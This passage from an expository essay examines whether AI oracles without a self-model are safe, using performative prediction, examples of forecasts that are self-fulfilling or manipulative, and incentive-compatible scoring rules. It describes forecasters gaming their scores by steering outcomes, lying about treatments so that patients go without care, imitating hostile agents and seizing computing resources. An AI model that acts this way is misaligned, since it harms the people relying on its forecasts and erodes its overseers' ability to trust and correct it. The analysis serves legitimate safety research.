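In a second test, a learner played the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lost it half a point immediately and gained it a full point in the next round. The learner was set to count only the immediate reward, so it should always have defected. The basic version did so without population-based training, but often cooperated with it. The learner's entire strategy was a single number, so it could not have contained a concept of itself. Q-learning, another standard reinforcement learning method, cooperated 80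 to 90 per cent of the time in three runs out of five, even without any selection between learners. Because it usually repeated its last move, it tended to cooperate in the same rounds in which it was rewarded for having cooperated before.

Releasing several versions and keeping the best forecaster, which Bengio and colleagues forbid, would expose self-unaware oracles to the same kind of selection. Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent it by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's sacrifice benefited another. This worked well in the two simple tests but not in a simulated news service, where showing an article increased users' interest in its subject. In that simulation, population-based training produced accurate recommenders sooner but also changed users' interests more. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60 per cent accurate,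 so weak systems could pass a test that stronger ones would fail.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A predictor can also change the world without any selection between systems. In *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, Demski imagined a machine that predicts everything from the weather to politics. Once people rely on such a machine, its forecasts help cause what happens. Machine learning researchers call this performative prediction. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give the example of a bank that rates a borrower as risky and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default. A credit-scoring formula can have this effect without containing any information about itself. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* quotes a similar complaint by Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, that credit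 scores can create the financial distress they are supposed to detect.

An invented example shows how far the effect can go. In an ordinary week, a city has a 0.2 chance of running out of petrol. If a forecaster publishes a probability p of a shortage, some drivers fill their tanks early, and the chance becomes

f(p) = 0.2 + 0.7p.

A forecaster that does not account for its effect has learned from weeks without forecasts, so it publishes a 0.2 chance of a shortage, which raises the real chance to 0.34. Its developers then retrain it on the weeks when people read its forecasts. Shortages occurred in 34 per cent of those weeks, so it publishes 0.34, which raises the chance to 0.438. Further retraining moves the forecast to 0.438, then 0.507, and after eleven rounds it is within one percentage point of the fixed point, 0.667.

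As with the shop, the forecaster can reach this point without a self-model. Yet shortages are now more than three times as common as they would be without the forecaster.

Now suppose the forecaster knows its effect and minimises its expected squared error, which by the formula used for the shop is

0.2 + 0.3p − 0.4p².

The expected squared error is 0.222 at the fixed point but only 0.1 at p = 1, so the forecaster announces a certain shortage, and the real chance rises to 0.9. Ignorance helps somewhat here, because it leads to a 0.667 chance of shortage instead of 0.9. Keeping the forecast secret would be better still, because the chance would stay at 0.2.

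Perdomo and colleagues call a forecast like 0.667 performatively stable, because retraining on its results would leave it unchanged. They call a forecast like 1 performatively optimal, because no other forecast scores better when the score includes the forecast's own effects. They prove that retraining settles at a stable point if people react weakly enough and the measure of error has a suitable shape, but otherwise it may never settle.

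Byrnes's rule against learning during use would stop the drift after the first step. The forecast would stay at 0.2 and the real chance at 0.34, so the forecaster would be wrong but do much less harm. Researchers on performative prediction often have a contrary goal, which the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes as finding models that work well on the data those models bring about, in some cases by anticipating the change. A developer who used such a method would teach the predictor about its own effects.

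The same drift affects Byrnes's system for guessing share prices, which stops expecting any price to fall because people secretly buy the shares it favours. In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, he compared this to a witch who reads a man's mind and acts on his hunches, leaving him with a distorted view of how the world works. He suggested three remedies. People could leave the system alone until its training ends, look at its guesses but never act on them in a way that affects its data, or tell it what they have seen, so that it can learn that a price rose because people read a guess and bought the shares.

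The third remedy corrects the distortion by giving the system more knowledge of its influence. The system could store that knowledge as a fact about some machine whose guesses people read, so it might still meet Byrnes's definition of self-unawareness. But it would be in the same position as the learner that knew everything about machine M except that it was M.

### Steering by third-person reasoning

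The manipulative predictions that worried Byrnes in August 2019 don't require a self-model either. In the solar-cell example, the system can learn from earlier sessions that articles about a material follow a sentence naming it. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.6 to pyrite being the right answer and 0.4 to hematite. Articles on pyrite are harder for it to predict, so it gives the most likely pyrite article a probability of 0.001 and the most likely hematite article 0.01 (both far too high for real articles).

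If the system searches for the most probable combination of answer and article, pyrite gets 0.6 × 0.001 = 0.0006 and hematite gets 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004. It answers "hematite" because the article that would follow is easier to predict. A commenter pointed out that a system picking at random according to the probabilities would still say "pyrite" 60 per cent of the time. Byrnes agreed with the logic, but expected practical systems to use shortcuts that sometimes get it wrong.

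His own method of asking for the most probable future with a cancer cure has the same weakness. If the description covers what happens after the cure, the search will favour futures that are easy to predict over likely discoveries. The plague he worried about would leave a very predictable world.

Maxwell titled his follow-up post "Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness". Suppose the famous oracle in Mexico doesn't know that it is that oracle, but has read in the newspapers that the oracle in Mexico is always right. When somebody asks it about the nervous bank, it can reason that the oracle in Mexico will publish a forecast, that depositors will react, and that the forecast will turn out to be correct. Only a fixed point, a forecast that still holds after depositors react to it, fits all three facts, so it reports one. Because it is in fact the oracle in Mexico, depositors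 react to its report and the report comes true.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a bank with three fixed points, where the chance of a run is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9. With the paper's formula for the depositors' reaction, repeated retraining takes any first forecast below 0.6 down to 0.1 and any above it up to 0.9. A self-unaware forecaster's first forecast therefore determines whether the result is a sound bank or a probable collapse, though the forecaster doesn't choose between them. Oesterheld and colleagues think this may be safer than letting a forecaster pick the fixed point that gives it the best score, but it is still a poor way to decide what happens to a bank.

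### Honest forecasts and good outcomes

Oesterheld and colleagues also asked whether a better scoring rule could make a forecaster honest when the forecaster knows how its forecasts affect the outcome. They prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases where a dishonest forecast scores best, even if only one honest forecast exists. In their simulations of 948 random worlds with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecast was on average a distance of 0.1 from the true probabilities.

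With only two possible outcomes, a specially designed scoring rule can make the error as small as the designer likes. In the petrol example, one such rule would move the forecast from 1 to 0.70, where the real chance is 0.69. But the rule has to reward accuracy very unevenly. Oesterheld and colleagues compare it to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Even when the forecast is nearly accurate, the city still runs out of petrol in most weeks.

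*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) illustrates the gap between accuracy and benefit with a hospital example. An intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70 per cent. Among patients of a certain type, 90 per cent die without the extra care and 20 per cent die with it. No forecast is correct for these patients, because any forecast above 70 per cent triggers the care that lowers their death rate to 20 per cent, and any other forecast leaves the rate at 90 per cent. Gradient descent therefore moves the forecast back and forth across the threshold. A forecaster that maximises its score predicts exactly 70 per cent, so the patients get no extra care and 90 per cent die.

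Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster allowed to randomise can always match outcomes on average, however people react. In the hospital, it could forecast a 70 per cent risk of death for five patients in seven and a very slightly higher risk for the other two. About 90 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second would die, or 70 per cent overall. Judged by their average, the forecasts would look excellent, but extra care for everyone would have cut the death rate to 20 per cent. Perdomo warns that accurate forecasts of this kind can be undesirable. A forecaster could arrive at them by adjusting to past results, without any concept of itself.

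It would help if the hospital requested separate forecasts for patients who receive extra care and patients who don't. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) calls an outcome "forecast-invariant" if the forecast no longer affects it once the action is fixed. The honest answers here are 20 per cent with extra care and 90 per cent without, and they stay the same when somebody reads them.

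However, a forecaster that knows the hospital acts on its forecasts can reduce its expected error by lying about the treatment. The hospital can check only the forecast for the action it takes. An honest forecast has an expected squared error of 0.16 if the patient gets extra care, but only 0.09 if not, because death is then easier to predict. The forecaster therefore does better by predicting that more than 90 per cent of patients would die with extra care, so that the hospital withholds it. A forecaster without self-knowledge has no such incentive, so Byrnes's design would remove this kind of harm.

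Hudson's method removes a predictor's motive to steer the world but leaves its knowledge of itself intact. At least two forecasters answer, and each is scored relative to the average of the others. Pushing the hospital towards an easy case raises all their scores equally, so none gains an advantage. Suppose two forecasters both claim that 95 per cent of patients die with extra care. If one switches to the honest 20 per cent and the hospital acts on the more favourable forecast, the patients get the care. The honest forecaster's expected error is then 0.16, compared with about 0.72 for its rival. Hudson proves that this kind of competition leads to the best action if all the forecasters know the same facts. He also proves that no other symmetric scoring rule does this, so honest incentives are unlikely to arise by accident.

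Hudson tested the method on small networks advising a simulated decision-maker with eight possible actions. He designed the training so that the networks could gain from influencing the decision. Without competition, they became more accurate about the action the decision-maker chose but less accurate about the actions overall, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. With competition, accuracy and results both kept improving. He also retrained networks that had already learned to manipulate the choice. Competition between two slightly different forecasts reduced the manipulation faster than removing the reward for it did.

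Neither Hudson's networks nor Krueger's learners were language models. The experiments show that these incentives can shape a learner's behaviour, but not how often this would happen in a large oracle.

### Agents inside the prediction

A predictor with no goals may still have to predict an agent that has goals. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) consider a predictor that makes each prediction as accurate as possible. They expect that it would never turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its predictions, unless it was predicting an agent that would do so. If it has to continue a document that a hostile AI probably wrote, the most accurate continuation may be manipulative. Hubinger and colleagues compare such a predictor to a person doing his best to imitate a malign superintelligence, and say that nobody should trust him even though he isn't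 one himself.

The oracle's ignorance of itself gives no protection here, because the goal and the plan belong to the character it predicts. The oracle can predict that character in the third person, as a novelist writes a murderer, even if the character knows exactly what it is and what it wants.

Hubinger and colleagues propose wording the request so that the model predicts trustworthy humans. Byrnes similarly suggested asking about a group with no access to AI oracles. But people can specify only what the model would observe, such as a document with a scientist's name on it, and not that a scientist wrote it. If the model predicts that AI systems will write many of the documents that carry scientists' names, its answer may be a prediction of what one of those systems would write.

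A simulated person who tries to escape from what he believes is a simulation raises a similar problem. Byrnes suggested protecting the system from such threats during early training and later letting it protect itself. It would learn either not to imitate a possibly hostile mind step by step or to do so only in a secure compartment. He expected this caution from a "self-aware, aligned AGI". A self-unaware oracle couldn't defend itself this way, because it wouldn't know that the simulation was running inside it.

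### How much protection ignorance gives

Hudson lists four ways in which a predictor could start exploiting its influence even if nobody trains it to. The model might search for the forecast with the highest expected score. Something other than gradient descent, such as competition between companies, might select the model. It might learn from historical data and behave differently once its answers matter. Or developers might create it by a method that doesn't use gradients. Self-unawareness blocks a search in which the model weighs the effects of its own answers, and it would keep historical training from producing a model that does this later. It doesn't block selection, as Krueger's one-number learner shows.

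People can also use a self-unaware predictor to steer others. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that companies whose predictions are highly influential can use them to push whole populations towards more profitable outcomes. This doesn't depend on what the predictor knows about itself, because the company has the motive.

The safety conditional is therefore well supported for one kind of harm, in which an oracle works out what its answers will cause and chooses them for that reason. This is the most important kind because it includes planned deception and seizures of power. To guard against other harms, the makers of a self-unaware oracle would still have to freeze its learning before use, avoid selecting it by its results in the world, and be careful about whom it predicts. The makers of an indifferent oracle need much the same precautions.

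The earlier calculation set a, the chance that a self-unaware oracle is safe, at 0.95. That figure assumes that the oracle's makers also take these precautions. If they retrained the oracle every week on the results of its own forecasts and a fell to 0.6, the total would fall from 0.625 to 0.45, with q at 0.5 and b at 0.3.

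## Whether an oracle without self-knowledge would still be useful

These precautions are worth taking only if the oracle can answer questions that people care about. A doctor who asks how to treat a rare disease also wants to know how likely the answer is to be right, what it is based on and what is still unknown. Human experts answer such questions partly by thinking about themselves. If an oracle needs a self-model to answer them, Byrnes's design could be safe but too weak to be useful.

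### Learning without a self-model

An oracle has to learn to answer hard questions. Learning changes the oracle, and critics of oracles argue that a system needs a good model of itself to learn well. It has to notice what it is missing, plan how to find it and avoid damaging what it already knows.

Byrnes came to share part of this worry. In a footnote to *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, he had argued that Einstein invented relativity by searching through models in his head, recombining them and keeping the ones that gave simple, accurate predictions. He later turned to reinforcement learning because he doubted that prediction alone could lead to such discoveries. Some answers just come to mind, but for harder problems a thinker has to learn how to break the question into parts, brainstorm and give up on dead ends. He also worried that removing a system's self-awareness might remove its ability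 to manage its own thinking. Levine and colleagues mention a possible test, suggested by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, of whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

One reply is that an oracle needs only some kinds of self-knowledge. It needs to ask what it is missing and how to find it, but not to think of itself as a machine that could answer faster with more computing power. That second thought could lead it to seize other computers. In principle a system could have the first thought without the second, but the critics doubt that anyone could train it that way, because the two are so closely related.

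Other software can also look for gaps in the oracle's knowledge. A librarian can list the subjects missing from a catalogue even if the catalogue has no entry for itself. Ordinary code could put a million questions to a frozen world-model and list those for which the model spreads its probability over many answers. *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG* (Marina, Ivanov and colleagues, 2025) used only information from outside the model about each question to decide when a language model should look something up before answering. It matched the performance of complex methods that rely on the model's own uncertainty, with less computation.

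Deciding what to learn next is riskier. Byrnes noted in *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* that an entomologist and a botanist can look at the same garden and learn different things, because their goals direct their attention. He wanted an oracle without such goals, and suggested that people could mark some of the hidden data as worth longer thought. A program could instead fetch more text on whatever the oracle predicts badly. That would probably be more efficient, but the oracle's guesses would affect its later training data, which Byrnes wanted to fix in advance.

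A system's knowledge of why it gave an answer may be the hardest kind of self-knowledge to replace. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) compares models' explanations of their own answers with explanations from unrelated models that had given the same answers. In every family of models tested, the models' own explanations were more useful for predicting their behaviour. This suggests that a model has information about its answers that outsiders lack. It doesn't show that the model needs a concept of itself, since a network could explain an answer well without recognising the answer as its own.

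### Judging whether an answer is right

A system is calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are right 80 per cent of the time. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving 15 assistants 200 multiple-choice questions. Some were practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The score was the average squared error, so lower was better. The best two assistants scored 0.103 and a human volunteer 0.105. Five assistants did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and always stating 25 per cent confidence.

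Assistants can be much less reliable at the edge of their abilities. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it had at least an even chance of solving. They removed unsuitable problems, leaving 87. The model's average forecast of success was 61.7 per cent, but it solved only nine, or 10.3 per cent. Its forecasts still helped to rank the problems. It solved three of the eight it gave an 80 to 89 per cent chance, but only two of the 42 it gave a 50 to 59 per cent chance. A user with this record could read "82 per cent" as roughly 38 per cent without the model having to learn anything about itself, though eight problems are a small basis for the correction.

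Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* that several frontier models became more overconfident as they worked through multi-step tasks.

All of these models were assistants that call themselves AIs, so that self-description evidently doesn't guarantee good calibration. Base models can be well calibrated without special training. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Base models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence.

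Nakkiran and colleagues explain this as a by-product of predicting text. Suppose a model gives its top answers a probability of 70 per cent, but they are right only 60 per cent of the time. Moving some of that probability to other answers would improve its predictions, so training should push it to do that. To do this, the network needs some internal estimate, before it writes the first word, of which answer it will give. That estimate is information about its own output, but the network could represent it as a forecast of how a document will continue, so it could still be self-unaware by Byrnes's definition.

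This calibration broke down when the models reasoned in writing before answering. Nakkiran and colleagues had expected this, because a model can't easily predict what answer a long chain of reasoning will reach. Reinforcement learning for following instructions also damaged calibration. An oracle might therefore lose its built-in confidence estimates on the hard questions where people need them most.

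Another system could estimate how likely the oracle's answers are to be correct. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained two large models, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, to predict whether Llama would answer exam questions correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6 per cent of the time and Qwen's 78.2 per cent. A much smaller model also predicted well after training on records of which questions eight models had answered correctly. Developers could train such a predictor for an oracle without self-knowledge and keep the records out of the oracle's world-model.

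There is some evidence that an outside judge would be slightly worse at predicting whether a model will answer correctly than a judge that can read the model's activations. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to make this prediction from a model's activations. Probes on another model's activations usually did about as well. But models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, which could hide any information found only in a model's own activations. When the researchers limited the comparison to questions that only one of the two models answered correctly, a model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5 per cent on factual questions and none in mathematics. Even this small advantage doesn't require the oracle to have a self-model, because the probe is a separate program.

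### Asking a system that doesn't know it is being asked

Since a self-unaware oracle can't work out what a questioner means, the wording of a question matters more than it does with an assistant. Khaitan and colleagues describe two model answers that were correct for the problems as written but exploited missing conditions. In one, setting a quantity to zero left an equation with no real content. A good assistant might have pointed out the mistake and asked what the user intended. A self-unaware oracle can't do that, but the user could ask it, entirely in the third person, what the mathematician who posed the problem would think of the solution.

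An oracle that fills gaps in text may also give false answers, because it predicts what a fallible author would write. Byrnes suggested marking reliable documents with a flag during training and putting the same flag in front of questions. He hoped the system would learn to associate the flag with truth.

He also thought that people could ask the oracle to improve itself by holding up "a giant mirror" and asking how scientists might make this type of system better. They could also show it a recording of its own calculations, which would make its model of such oracles more accurate. But the recording might contain evidence that would let machine M's learner work out that it was M. It would be safer to ask about a general design without showing the oracle any record of its own activity.

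### Questions about a world without AI

More than a billion people now use AI, so an oracle that predicts the real world has to predict how AI will influence them. Byrnes wanted to ask the oracle about a world without artificial general intelligence, which would avoid most self-reference. Hudson and Treutlein object that a world where nobody can build oracles is fundamentally unlike ours. They think people there might produce useful research on AI safety, but not good policies for delaying the deployment of powerful AI.

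It is also hard to decide what to leave out of that world. Hudson and Treutlein point out that many existing programs make predictions, and that people can create asset bubbles without any technical help. Telling a model to ignore something may also not work. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that telling a modern model to act as if it were an earlier date doesn't reliably remove its later knowledge, especially when that knowledge bears only indirectly on the question. An oracle asked for the price of computer chips in a world without AI might still give a price that reflects demand from AI companies.

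Training only on old text removes more of that knowledge, but it also removes much other useful knowledge. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie describes 2026 as a world of steamships, railways and penny novels. Levine and colleagues found that talkie performed similarly to an otherwise identical modern model on basic language and number skills but did worse on knowledge questions. Removing questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 roughly halved the overall gap.

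Hudson and Treutlein suggest a compromise in which the oracle predicts a world where a very simple program answers in its place. For the shop whose customers react to forecasts, suppose the simple program always publishes 0.2. The oracle then predicts a 0.3 chance of closure. When people read that forecast, the real chance is 0.35, so the error is 0.05. If the oracle had predicted a world with no forecast, it would have published 0.2, with an error of 0.1. The compromise gives a more realistic answer without letting the oracle choose among fixed points, but somebody has to choose the simple program.

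How much any of this matters depends on the question:

| Question | Does the answer depend on AI being in the world? | How people could check it |
|---|---|---|
| What is a proof of this theorem? | No | Run a proof-checking program |
| How strongly does this molecule bind to a protein? | No | Do a laboratory experiment |
| Will doctors prescribe the new drug? | Probably, if AI advises them | Wait, though the forecast may affect the result |
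| What will computer chips cost next year? | Yes | Wait, though the forecast may affect the result |
| When should governments restrict AI? | Yes, since without AI there is nothing to restrict | No agreed test |

A valid proof and a molecule's properties are the same in the oracle's imagined world as in ours, but the wording of the request can still make the answer unreliable. Byrnes's method looks for a future in which somebody makes the discovery. According to Khaitan and colleagues, AI now solves, with some regularity, problems that defeated leading mathematicians for decades. If people without AI would need another century to prove a theorem, a future in which they prove it within ten years is extremely improbable, and Byrnes advised distrusting answers that depend on such futures. The questioner could allow 200 years instead, or ask only for the text of a proof and not for an account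 of its discovery.

### Competition from systems that act

The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that people will abandon systems that only give advice, because systems that act are faster and learn better. If a person accounts for half the delay in a share-trading decision, better software can at most double the speed of the whole process. Gwern also writes that in chess played with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves, but from about 2007 players increasingly lost because of human mistakes, including misplaced mouse clicks.

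His argument about learning is a stronger objection to Byrnes. An agent can always choose not to act, so in principle the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can also choose which data to study, how long to think and which experiments to run. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* reports that many people in the industry now doubt that predicting text is enough to reach superhuman AI.

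This is a good reason to expect agents to be more capable, but it doesn't show that the advantage comes from a self-model. Gwern's examples of useful actions include attention, which lets a network focus on the relevant parts of its input. Every Transformer uses attention, including the base models that showed little sign of self-knowledge.

Byrnes replied to Gwern in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research* (2019) that if an oracle isn't powerful enough, people can ask it how to build a better one and make the changes themselves. They could also ask it to help design a safe agent.

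An invented example shows how much human review might slow improvement. Suppose an agent needs ten days for each round of improvement, while an oracle needs the same ten days plus 20 for people to review and build the new version. After 300 days, the agent has finished 30 rounds and the oracle ten. If each round makes a system 10 per cent better, the agent is about 17 times as good as at the start and the oracle only 2.6 times. For a drug that needs five years of clinical trials, however, the extra 20 days hardly matter. Gwern's economic argument is therefore strongest for trading, warfare and AI research, where human review takes up much of the total time.

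Byrnes also argued that societies can't avoid the problem by building something better than an oracle. However powerful a safe system is, someone will be tempted to build a more powerful and less safe one, so at some point people have to agree to stop. He thought oracles were a good place to stop because the rule would be simple: advanced AI may do nothing "except output pixels onto a screen". Inspectors would at least have a chance of checking compliance.

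Commenters replied that people who formally approve every decision may have little influence, and that companies would insist that each profitable upgrade still followed the rules. Byrnes conceded that his argument would be moot if no such agreement was possible. In 2022 he added a note that the post had some errors and no longer reflected his thinking.

Even a well-enforced rule of this kind would protect oracles only from competition with agents. An inspector can check whether an oracle has an internet connection, but nobody yet knows how to check whether it has a self-model. If self-models made oracles more accurate, a company could build an oracle with one and win customers from the makers of self-unaware oracles without breaking the rule.
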